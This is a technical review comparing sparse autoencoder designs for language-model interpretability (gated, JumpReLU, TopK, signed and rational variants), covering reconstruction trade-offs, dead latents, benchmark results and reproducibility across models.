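To find out whether gated SAEs learn better dictionaries, the team kept each SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a search algorithm that builds a reconstruction step by step. Each step adds the dictionary direction that best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed, then adjusts the coefficients of all the directions chosen so far. The algorithm stops when it has used a set number of directions. The team also required the coefficients to be non-negative, as they are in an SAE.

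Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat the search's results as a practical upper limit on what an encoder could do with the same dictionary, because the search is much more powerful than an SAE's encoder, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best combination. The search also gives a whole trade-off curve from a single dictionary, because the number of directions can be set without retraining.

At most sparsity levels, the gated dictionaries recovered slightly more of the loss, an advantage the paper calls "small but real". The best gated dictionary had an even smaller advantage over the best ReLU one, but the ReLU dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, while the gated one came from an SAE with an L0 of about 20.

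That difference in L0 may matter more than the small difference in quality. ReLU SAEs can learn good dictionaries when the L1 penalty is weak, but their encoders then activate many latents. A stronger penalty makes the encoder sparser but the dictionary worse. For example, when limited to 10 directions, the search did better with the dictionary of a ReLU SAE trained to an L0 of about 100 than with that of a ReLU SAE trained to an L0 of about 10. Gated SAEs combined a low L0 with a good dictionary.

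In Bal's toy model, L1 training also damaged the dictionary at low L0. With about four latents active per input, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty found 77% of the features that the toy model represented well, while TopK SAEs found all of them. With about ten active, both found 23%. Because the comparison is with TopK SAEs rather than gated ones, it supports the claim that the L1 penalty can harm a dictionary, but not that gating repairs the damage.

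The search also showed how well each encoder used its own dictionary. The gap between the encoder and the search was smaller for the gated SAE than for the ReLU SAE, and rescaling and shifting the ReLU SAE's magnitudes did not remove the difference. The ReLU encoder therefore seems to select latents less well, as well as underestimating their strength.

Much of the gap most likely comes from how the encoder selects latents, because in the two tests, correcting the magnitudes alone helped only a little and the best dictionaries of the two types were almost equal. We can't say exactly how much each factor contributes, because a dictionary and an encoder learn together and each affects what the other can do.

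### Would pruning close the gap?

A ReLU encoder can produce activations arbitrarily close to zero. These weak activations add little to the reconstruction but count as much towards L0 as strong ones. In the one-latent example with λ = 1, a true value of 0.6 gives an activation of 0.1, and switching the latent off raises the squared error only from 0.25 to 0.36. For a true value of 5, switching it off raises the error from 0.25 to 25.

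Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that pruning, or setting a ReLU SAE's weakest activations to zero after training, might be an easy way to close some of the gap, but they did not test it. Gated SAEs already have a threshold that removes weak activations. Weak activations might also explain part of the surprising result with the dictionaries, because a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 99 may have far fewer latents that matter on each input.

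There is some evidence that pruning works. Gao and colleagues replaced the ReLU in trained SAEs with a JumpReLU that had one fixed threshold for all latents. In some cases, an SAE trained with a weak L1 penalty and then pruned this way did better than one trained with a penalty strong enough to give the same L0 directly. This fits the finding that weakly penalised SAEs have better dictionaries. The experiment compared ReLU SAEs only with each other, so it can't show how close a pruned one would come to a gated SAE.

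Once a latent's direction is fixed, a JumpReLU still has three free parameters: the slope, the offset and the cut-off. Rescale-and-shift trains the slope and offset but can't raise the cut-off without also shrinking the magnitudes. Pruning raises the cut-off but doesn't correct the shrunken magnitudes. A fairer test would freeze the directions of a weakly penalised ReLU SAE and train all three parameters for each latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report no such test, so their experiments may overstate how much of the gated SAE's advantage comes from better directions.

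## How do trained gated and JumpReLU autoencoders compare?

In July 2024, three months after the gated SAE appeared, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared it with their new JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the model's activations better at the same L0. The gated SAEs had tied weights, so the two types could compute the same functions. The gap is therefore evidence about how to train such an encoder rather than evidence against the gated form.

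### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

The team trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31, for a total of nine sites. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point its training curve had levelled off. At each site the team trained JumpReLU and gated SAEs at several levels of sparsity, along with TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE keeps K pre-activations on each input, so its L0 equals K.

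The main measure was how much the language model's prediction error increased when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. At any given L0, JumpReLU SAEs caused a smaller increase than gated SAEs and matched or slightly outperformed TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the JumpReLU SAE "a mild improvement" over existing training methods.

All the SAEs had the same width and trained on the same number of tokens, which gave the gated SAEs a small advantage in compute because their auxiliary reconstruction adds computation to each training step. The choice of optimiser setting favoured the JumpReLU SAEs, since the team used low momentum for every SAE after finding that it slightly improved JumpReLU SAEs. The published results cover only one language model, although the team reports that preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

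### A second gated loss, and dead latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the gated SAEs with two different losses. The first was the original three-term loss. The second weights each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder column dᵢ:

λ Σ ReLU(π_gate,i(x)) ‖dᵢ‖

This weighting removes the need to hold the columns at length one. The second loss also uses the auxiliary reconstruction to train the decoder, while the original loss does not.

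The one-latent SAE suggests why these two changes belong together. Let the true value be g and the decoder column have length s. With a for the rectified gate pre-activation and h for the magnitude, the loss is

(g − hs)² + λas + (g − as)²

Training *a* brings the product *a·s* to *g* − λ/2. The penalty's gradient with respect to *s* is then λ*a*, which pushes the column to become shorter. If the auxiliary term can't train the decoder, nothing opposes this push, and the column keeps shrinking while the encoder raises *a* and *h* to compensate. If the auxiliary term can train the decoder, it contributes a gradient of −2*a*(*g* − *a·s*) = −λ*a*, which cancels the push exactly. In the earlier ablation on GELU-1L, where unfreezing the decoder did harm, the columns had a fixed length, so there was no push to cancel.

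The second loss matters mainly because of dead latents. When a latent's gate is closed on every input, its output and its rectified gate pre-activation are both zero and have zero gradient. None of the three loss terms can then train the latent, so it stays dead. The original gated loss therefore relies on resampling, a technique from Bricken and colleagues that periodically reinitializes the weights of dead latents.

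Even with resampling, about 40% of the latents in the original gated SAEs at layer 20 were dead, or some 52,000 per SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than one in ten million tokens. They checked about ten million tokens, so a dead latent fired at most about once. Gated SAEs trained with the second loss had few dead latents without resampling. JumpReLU SAEs also had few, as did TopK SAEs with an extra loss term meant to revive dead latents.

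It is less clear why the second loss keeps latents alive, because the decoder columns also started at length 0.1 instead of 1, which is a third change. All the encoders started as the transpose of their decoder. With 131,072 random columns of length 1 in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, the first reconstruction is then about 131,072 / (2 × 3,584) ≈ 18 times too large, and training has to push activations down everywhere at once. If the encoder and decoder vectors both have length 0.1, the factor is only 0.18. But a large first reconstruction can't be enough to kill latents, since the JumpReLU SAEs also started with columns of length 1 and few of their latents died.

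The two gated losses gave similar trade-off curves, and JumpReLU did better than both. The second loss largely removed dead latents, but gated SAEs trained with it still did worse than JumpReLU, so dead latents can't be the main reason for the difference.

### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Gated SAEs had fewer latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than JumpReLU and TopK SAEs did. This is another advantage, because these high-frequency latents tend to be harder to interpret. Gated SAEs had about as many latents active on over 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs, but considerably more among the SAEs with the best reconstructions.

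High-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, or fewer than 79 latents. This small share understates their importance because each one is active so often. Seventy such latents would account for at least 7 of the latents active on an average token, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100.

In a footnote, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated SAEs may already be close to the best trade-off possible without high-frequency latents. If so, a JumpReLU SAE trained with a loss that discouraged such latents would lose some or all of its advantage over gated SAEs. They did not train one to test this.

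In their own results, the share of high-frequency latents fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs, but JumpReLU's reconstruction advantage held across sparsity levels, so these latents are unlikely to explain all of the advantage. They could still explain part of it, since ten of them would make up less than 0.01% of the dictionary but supply at least one active latent per token on average.

Frequent latents are not necessarily a defect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), who studied Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs. They found pairs of frequent latents with opposing decoder directions, both aligned with the direction in which the activations vary most. Such a pair may act as a single latent that can be positive or negative.

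Five people each rated the interpretability of one latent from each of 81 SAEs. The 405 ratings were similarly distributed for gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. In an automated test, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The predictions were slightly better on average for JumpReLU than for gated latents, but the variation within each type was much larger than this difference.

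Neither test provides much evidence about high-frequency latents. People rated 135 latents from each type, and at a rate of 0.06%, a random sample of 135 would contain about 0.08 high-frequency latents on average. The finding that the types are similarly interpretable applies to typical latents, most of which are rarely active.

### Replications by other teams

Anthropic's interpretability team tested gated and TopK SAEs in June 2024, before JumpReLU SAEs appeared. Both had much lower squared error than standard L1-trained SAEs at the same L0, and they performed about equally well. The team had tuned them less than its standard SAEs, so unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the improvement. Its gated SAEs let the decoder columns vary in length, as in the second gated loss.

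The three types distributed their activity differently:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, K = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, K = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

At almost the same L0, the gated SAE had about 14 times as many moderately frequent latents as the standard SAE, but fewer very frequent ones. Even the sparser TopK SAE had nearly seven times as many latents with frequencies above 1% as the gated SAE. This fits the later result on Gemma 2 9B that gated SAEs have fewer latents at the highest frequencies.

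The team also rated 100 latents for consistency and complexity without knowing which type of SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between the types. The raters did not see examples of weak activation, because gated and TopK latents have recognisable patterns there that would have revealed their type. The ratings therefore exclude the activation range where the encoders differ most.

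In a run with K = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. The most frequent latents in a run with K = 20 looked much better. Anthropic's team concluded that methods that reduce shrinkage commonly produce frequent latents, and that the remedy is to aim for a lower L0, which these methods make practical. The team described all of this work as preliminary.

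Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced TopK SAEs for language models, had also found that TopK and gated SAEs have very similar trade-offs between L0 and squared error. The two replications support the claim that both designs improve on the standard SAE. They don't show whether the improvement comes from the encoder or its training, because each comparison changes both. TopK and gated encoders also compute different kinds of functions, since whether a TopK latent is active depends on how strong the others are.

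### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison that includes both gated and JumpReLU SAEs, in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They trained all of them on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

Among SAEs with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. (Matryoshka SAEs learn features at several levels of generality at once, and p-annealing is an alternative sparsity loss.) Between an L0 of 100 and 500, the first five types were nearly equal. A different team had found JumpReLU's advantage over gated SAEs again, on a smaller model and with a sixteenth of the training data, but only for the sparser SAEs.

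All the autoencoder types used the same learning rate, about four times the one used on Gemma 2 9B. That rate may have suited some types better than others, which could partly explain a difference of one place in the ranking.

The other tests ask whether an SAE's latents are useful:

- **Feature absorption** occurs when a general latent has unexplained gaps. A latent for words beginning with S might miss 5% of them because more specific latents have taken those words over.
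- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. The test removes a few latents related to gender and measures whether the classifier improves.
- **RAVEL** tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave a related fact alone. The language model might come to place Paris in Japan but should still treat French as the city's language.
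- **Targeted probe perturbation** measures whether removing the latents for one category affects the detection of others.

Gated and JumpReLU SAEs both did better than ReLU SAEs on all four. Karvonen and colleagues report that neither of the two was better overall. Matryoshka SAEs stood out, coming first on five of the eight tests despite middling reconstructions. P-annealing SAEs reconstructed less well than gated SAEs but showed less absorption. A small lead in loss recovered, such as JumpReLU's over gated, is therefore weak evidence that the leading SAE's latents will be more useful.

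Some of the tests used to compare SAEs may also be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks such tests on artificial data with about 16,000 known features, where one can measure directly how many features an SAE has found. The SAEs tested include three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one built from the true features. According to the summary in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, several benchmark scores were noisy or failed to track how well an SAE had recovered the true features.

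Newer benchmarks have mostly dropped gated SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which supplies that artificial data, compares five types and finds JumpReLU and BatchTopK roughly equal in both reconstruction and the quality of their latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four types on three language models. Both papers include JumpReLU but not gated SAEs, so they don't show how the two compare.

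### Do the same latents appear in every training run?

One exception, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), tests both types by training each SAE several times from different random starting points and checking whether the same latents reappear. A latent counts as shared if its decoder column has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a decoder column from another run. The table gives the percentage shared among the 50 latents whose removal most increases the language model's prediction error.

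| Language model | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75 | 63 | 95 |

Gated SAEs were more reproducible on five of the eight models, in three cases by a wide margin. But across the whole dictionary, the two types were usually within a few percentage points of each other. The gated results also depended heavily on the sparsity penalty. On Pythia-6.9B, increasing the penalty coefficient from 7 to 8 raised the shared percentage from 15 to 77, while L0 fell from about 70 to 58.

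The training procedure for the JumpReLU SAEs in the table set their thresholds from the data and recalibrated them periodically, instead of learning them by gradient descent. The results therefore don't apply directly to the training method that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used on Gemma 2 9B.

A smaller test on GPT-2 did use learned thresholds. JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 57.0 left 16.3% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, while gated SAEs with an L0 of 56.8 left 15.7%. This difference is too small to be good evidence that gated SAEs were better, because the paper's figures for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 vary by more than that between evaluations. But JumpReLU lacked its usual advantage, likely because training was short. It used about 82 million activations drawn from a pool of 5 million, or roughly 1% of the training on Gemma 2 9B, which may be too little for a narrow straight-through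 estimator.

### Changing only the loss

The most direct evidence about the gated loss comes from another experiment on GPT-2 in the same paper. It keeps the tied gated encoder and adds a small L1 penalty on the latents' final activations, which the original loss leaves unpenalised. The penalty can train all the parameters that affect those activations, or only some of them:

| What the added penalty trains | Top 50 shared | L0 | Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction |
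|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 11% | 56.8 | 15.7% |
| All parameters behind the activations | 92% | 55.1 | 14.7% |
| Only b_mag and r_mag | 89% | 54.9 | 14.7% |
| Only the shared encoder | 10% | 55.0 | 14.8% |

The encoder can compute the same functions in all four rows, so the differences must come from training. Almost all of the gain in reproducibility comes from penalising b_mag and r_mag, the two parameters that the gated loss exempts from the L1 penalty. Exempting them prevents shrinkage, but it also lets gated SAEs, like TopK SAEs, learn different sets of cancelling latents in different runs.

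Training only the shared encoder reduced reconstruction error almost as much as the other options, but it made the important latents no more reproducible. An ordinary test of loss recovered could easily miss this difference between the SAEs.

GPT-2 is an extreme case, since a single direction accounts for about 97% of the variance at the layer studied. An added L1 penalty might help much less on a model such as Gemma-2-2B, where the important latents of gated SAEs were already fairly reproducible. The experiment does show that a gated SAE's results can change greatly without any change to its encoder, so a poor score for gated SAEs may reflect the particular way they were trained.

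### What public releases use

Training SAEs for every layer of a language model is expensive, so many researchers use sets that others have released. None of the five large releases compared in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses gated SAEs:

| Release | Language models | Activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK |
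| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | JumpReLU |

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024, a month after the comparison on Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma Scope team, which included most of the researchers behind that comparison, chose JumpReLU because it offered a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than gated and TopK SAEs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Instruct SAE team gave the same reason in June 2026 and added that Gemma Scope had performed well in practice. It also valued that a JumpReLU SAE can use more latents on some tokens than on others, which a TopK SAE can't. That would also be a reason to prefer a gated SAE to TopK.

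The Qwen team's own release a month earlier, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), uses TopK with K set to 50 or 100, plus Gao and colleagues' extra loss term to reduce dead latents. By the end of training, almost none of its SAEs had a significant number of dead latents. The team does not compare TopK with JumpReLU or gated SAEs.

These choices are weak evidence about which type is best. Gemma Scope's choice is based on its own team's experiments, and Qwen3-Instruct SAE's is based largely on Gemma Scope, so the two are not independent tests. JumpReLU also has practical advantages, since it needs no auxiliary reconstruction during training and avoids the partial sorting that TopK requires.

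Because the conversion is exact, a team could also train a tied gated SAE and publish it in JumpReLU form.

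## Do encoders more flexible than a single threshold do better?

An encoder can be more flexible than a tied gated one if it lets a latent's output go negative, makes that output nonlinear above the threshold, or measures magnitude along a second direction. Recent designs usually change the training too, so we can't tell from a better score alone which of these freedoms helped.

### Letting activations be negative

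If activations can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder columns to represent an axis such as male to female. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits one concept in two. They point to word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" also leads roughly from "king" to "queen", so the sign of a coefficient carries meaning.

Their analysis of activation functions as proximal operators suggests fixing this by keeping TopK's limit of k active latents but allowing negative coefficients. The resulting function, AbsTopK, keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the pre-activations are 3, −5, 1 and −2 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5.

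Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. On six SAEBench tests at these eight layers, it scored highest in 40 of 48 cases and tied in one. Its lead was most consistent on spurious correlation removal, where it came first at every layer (0.35 against 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B). On the other tests it sometimes scored below another SAE, as on sparse probing at layer 20 of the same model (0.81 against 0.84 for TopK).

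They also used the SAEs to steer Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B towards safer answers. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3, and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.3 to 75.9. JumpReLU gave 79.1 and 75.0. Difference-in-means, a simple method that needs labelled examples of the concept, gave 80.6 and 75.8. At the other three sites, difference-in-means had a higher safety score than AbsTopK.

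These comparisons favour AbsTopK in two ways. The first is that Zhu and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same width, which gave AbsTopK twice as many directions to choose from. A signed latent with pre-activation u and decoder column d is equivalent to two non-negative latents, one with pre-activation u and column d, the other with −u and −d. For example, if u = −5, the second latent outputs 5 and contributes 5 × (−d), the same as the signed latent. The k largest values in the doubled list are also the k largest absolute values in the original, so an AbsTopK SAE with M latents computes the same function as a TopK SAE with 2M latents in opposing pairs. A TopK SAE of double width might therefore have done as well.

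The JumpReLU baseline was also weak. Zhu and colleagues trained on about 123 million activations (30,000 steps of 4,096), with a narrow straight-through estimator that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used with 8 billion activations. For the reconstruction curves, they varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand.

### A gated latent with two thresholds

Zhu and colleagues left a two-sided JumpReLU to future work, and a team at Amazon Web Services built a gated version in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Each latent computes one projection and one gate pre-activation:

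t = d · (x − b_dec)

π = αt + β

Its output is

ReLU(g₊t + b_mag) if π > δ₊

−ReLU(−g₋t + b_mag) if π < −δ₋

0 otherwise

The direction d is the latent's decoder column, so this SAE has no separate encoder matrix. The factors α, g₊ and g₋ are positive, and δ₊ and δ₋ set the edges of a dead zone where the latent is inactive.

The tied form uses one δ and one g for both sides. Let z = gt, and take b_mag = 0 for simplicity. The latent then outputs z whenever z is above θ₊ or below −θ₋, and zero in between, where

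θ₊ = g(δ − β)/α and θ₋ = g(δ + β)/α

If both values are positive, this is a JumpReLU with one threshold on each side of zero. With α = g = 1, δ = 2 and β = −1, the thresholds are 3 and −1, so projections of 3.5 and −1.5 are unchanged, while a projection of 2 becomes 0. A positive b_mag moves the output further from zero on both sides.

A two-sided latent can replace two one-sided gated latents with opposite columns, so a fair comparison is with a gated SAE twice as wide. The team first made this comparison on artificial data with 128 signed axes in 512 dimensions, each present in 5% of inputs. A signed SAE with 128 latents and a one-sided gated SAE with 256 latents both had a mean squared error of 0.00996, while a one-sided gated SAE with 128 latents had an error of 0.0130. A signed SAE with soft thresholding had an error of 0.0111, so allowing signed latents accounted for much of the improvement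 and avoiding shrinkage accounted for the rest. But the team built these data from signed axes, and a language model's activations may not have that structure.

### Half the width on real activations

For the main test, the team trained SAEs on a middle layer of Pythia-1B and of SmolLM3-3B, at the MLP output, attention output and residual stream, with three random seeds for each. The signed SAEs had 16,384 latents, and the gated ones had either 16,384 or 32,768. The main measure was R², the share of activation variance that the reconstruction explains.

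In three of the six settings, the half-width signed SAE matched or beat the full-width gated SAE at every L0 that both covered. In the other three, its R² was never more than 0.025 lower. The table gives the differences at an L0 of 64, with approximate numbers of live latents worked out from the published shares:

| Setting | R² minus that of the full-width gated SAE | R² minus that of the half-width gated SAE | Live latents: signed | Live latents: gated, full width | Live latents: gated, half width |
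|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | +0.017 | 16,400 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.008 | 7,000 | 2,600 | 2,700 |
| Pythia-1B, residual | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | 16,400 | 15,000 | 16,100 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | +0.013 | 16,400 | 5,900 | 7,900 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.006 | 11,100 | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual | −0.001 | −0.002 | 13,800 | 14,200 | 15,500 |

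In four of the six settings, a large majority of the full-width gated SAEs' latents were dead, and doubling the width added almost no live latents in any setting. On the MLP outputs, where the signed SAE clearly did better, it had two to three times as many live latents as the full-width gated SAE, despite having fewer latents in total.

On the residual streams, where the numbers of live latents were similar, R² differed by 0.002 or less, although on SmolLM3-3B it was already about 0.99, which left little room for a difference. On the attention outputs, the signed SAE had far more live latents but reconstructed slightly worse. The experiment therefore shows that the signed design kept more latents in use, but gives little evidence that signs improve reconstruction when the number of live latents is equal. A gated SAE trained with fewer dead latents, as in the July 2024 comparison on Gemma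 2 9B, would have been a stronger baseline.

Part of the gain also depends on initialization. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, the full-width signed SAE had an R² of 0.741, against 0.711 for the gated SAE. Starting the dead zone at a half-width of 0.001 instead of the usual 0.1 lowered the signed SAE's R² to 0.715 and raised the share of dead latents from 0.8% to 27%. This removed most of the advantage, although the encoder could still compute the same functions. A negative initial gate bias would similarly silence weak projections in a one-sided gate, but the paper does not test whether this would help the gated baseline. Initialization can't explain the whole gain, though, because the signed SAE also did better on SmolLM3-3B's MLP output with a starting half-width of 0.001.

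AbsTopK did worse than both on Pythia-1B's MLP output, with an R² of 0.666 and no dead latents. It used its own encoder matrix, so the selection rule wasn't the only difference. Still, a one-sided gated SAE beat a signed one of the same width here, which is a reason not to credit signs alone for better results.

### What the signed gate could do without

Sam Marks had asked what happens to a gated SAE trained without its auxiliary reconstruction. With the two-sided gate, L0 stayed near 2 regardless of the sparsity penalty, about 98% of latents died, and loss recovered fell to about 28%. The team blocks the gradients of the gate's loss terms from reaching d, so those terms train only α, β and the thresholds. Without the auxiliary term, nothing stops the sparsity penalty from closing the gates, as Rohin Shah had argued for the one-sided case. The term's exact weight hardly matters, since at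 half width, weights of 0.3, 1 and 3 gave the same R² to within 0.001 at equal L0.

Using separate scales for positive and negative activations gave no measurable improvement. On Pythia-1B's MLP output at full width, R² was 0.742 with a shared scale and 0.741 with separate ones. Even on artificial data whose positive and negative magnitudes came from different distributions, the errors were 0.009964 and 0.009963. At half width, sharing both the scale and the threshold gave a slightly higher R² than separating them (0.7193 against 0.7169), and the team recommends the fully tied form.

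The learned thresholds made training less stable. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, 17 of 24 full-width signed runs collapsed, with R² as low as −4.3, while none of the 24 gated runs did. The collapses typically began within a few steps of when the thresholds started to train. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented them.

The two sides of a latent usually don't have opposite meanings either. The team showed two language models, acting as judges, text that activated each side of 150 latents, without saying which method each latent came from. Of the 135 latents on which the judges agreed, only 2 had clearly opposed sides, such as concrete countable nouns against abstract plurals. The judges found the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for random pairings (65%). AbsTopK latents did no better. Zhu and colleagues base their case for signed activations on opposite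 concepts such as male and female, but in this audit the two signs of most latents represented unrelated things stored in one column.

The sign did matter in interventions on the language model. Pushing a signed latent up and then down changed the next-token predictions in nearly opposite ways, with an average score of 0.83, where 1 is an exact mirror image. Two gated latents with nearly opposite columns scored below zero, so activating either one changed the predictions in a similar way. A signed latent may therefore be a convenient control even when its two sides don't have opposite meanings.

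### Learning the shape of the activation function

Above its threshold, a JumpReLU outputs the pre-activation unchanged, but a smaller value can be a better estimate. In the earlier toy example, where noise and a real concept are equally common, a projection of 1.1 comes from the concept only about 42% of the time. If the correct output for noise is zero, the output that minimises squared error is 0.42 × 1.1 ≈ 0.46. At a projection of 2, the concept is present 94% of the time and the best output is about 1.87. With the cut-off still at 1, replacing the unchanged pre-activation with a curve through these values lowers the mean squared error from about 0.21 to about 0.17.

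*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) fits such a curve during training. Its activation function applies a ReLU to the ratio of a degree-nine polynomial to a degree-eight polynomial. All latents share the same curve, so it adds only 20 parameters to the entire SAE.

They start from a finished SAE. A JumpReLU SAE has a different threshold for each latent, which one shared curve can't reproduce, so they first rescale each latent by its own threshold:

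v = (z − θ)/θ

The latent then outputs v + 1 if v is positive and 0 otherwise, and its decoder column becomes θ times as long. With θ = 2.5 and z = 2.9, v is 0.16, the output is 1.16, and the contribution to the reconstruction is 1.16 × 2.5 = 2.9 times the original column, as before. Every latent now has the same jump, from 0 to 1 at v = 0. A steep but continuous rational curve approximates that jump, and after a short fit the copy's reconstruction error is within 1–3% of the original's. Yin and colleagues then fine-tune all the weights together with the curve on about 20 million tokens, using a penalty to keep L0 at its original value.

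A more flexible encoder helped very little on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for SAEs that began as JumpReLUs. With 16,384 latents, the error fell by at most 0.9% across six sparsity levels. With 65,536 latents, it rose at five of the six levels, also by at most 0.9%. The share of live latents changed by less than two percentage points at both widths.

The error of SAEs that began as TopK also changed little, but in some settings many more of their latents were alive. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 640, the share of live latents rose from 71% to 91%, but at an L0 of about 20, it fell from 87% to 69%.

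ReLU SAEs gained far more. All 18 that Yin and colleagues converted on Gemma-2-2B improved, and the error of the densest one fell from 0.743 to 0.229. The learned curve started as a ReLU and developed a smooth jump near zero, so training produced something close to the shape that a JumpReLU has from the start.

Fine-tuning could have produced these gains without any change of shape. As a control, Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure on Pythia-160M with the curve fixed and only the encoder and decoder free to change. The errors below are multiplied by 100:

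| Starting SAE | L0 | Original error | After fine-tuning, fixed curve | After fine-tuning, learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For the ReLU SAE, the learned curve accounts for 0.85 of the total reduction of 0.91. The fixed-curve control was fine-tuned without an L1 penalty, so removing that penalty late in training did not fix a ReLU encoder. Wright and Sharkey's remedy similarly closed only part of the gap.

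For the JumpReLU SAE, the share of live latents rose from 81.0% to 99.9% with the activation function's shape fixed and to 100% with it learned. The revival therefore came from fine-tuning, which included an extra loss for dead latents, not from the shape of the activation function.

Yin and colleagues also prove that, under assumptions about a JumpReLU SAE's errors, some rational function does better than JumpReLU at the same L0. The function can have any degree, and the proof doesn't give the size of the gain for a particular SAE. The experiments suggest that once the activation function can jump, replacing the straight line above the jump with a curve adds little. But they cover only a short fine-tune from weights already adapted to a JumpReLU, and an SAE trained with a flexible curve from the start might learn different directions.

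### Several rounds, or a second direction

Before SAEs, sparse coding researchers added gates to a different kind of encoder. Learned ISTA, from 2010, implements a fixed number of rounds of proximal gradient descent with soft thresholding as layers of a neural network, and learns the layers' weights and thresholds. An SAE encoder corresponds to the first round.

Learned ISTA also suffers from shrinkage, and in 2020 Wu and colleagues proposed a gated version with the same motive as gated SAEs. According to *Compressive Sensing and Neural Networks from a Statistical Learning Perspective* (2020), a "gain gate" increases the output to compensate for high thresholds, and an "overshoot gate" pushes the estimate closer to the true coefficients. The gates need not add many weights. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) describes a version with five learned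 numbers per round: a threshold, a step size, two gate parameters and an overshoot parameter. This version computes its weight matrix from a known dictionary without training data, so it corrects magnitudes without learning a second set of directions.

Thresholds can also become more flexible without new parameters. *Learned ISTA with Error-based Thresholding for Adaptive Sparse Coding* (2021) adapts the thresholds to the current estimate's error on each input and reports faster convergence. Whether a coefficient is active then depends on more than its own projection, as it does for an untied gated latent. But the gains may not carry over to SAEs, because the dictionary is given in these sparse coding problems, while an SAE has to learn it along with the encoder.

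A signed or rational latent still depends on a single projection, so it cannot replace a second direction. The results above therefore don't show whether untied latents are useful. The most direct evidence is still the 2024 ablation on GELU-1L, where untying made the trade-off slightly worse. In that test, the untied SAE had about 50% more weights than the tied one. A stricter test would match the number of weights by giving the tied SAE 50% more latents.
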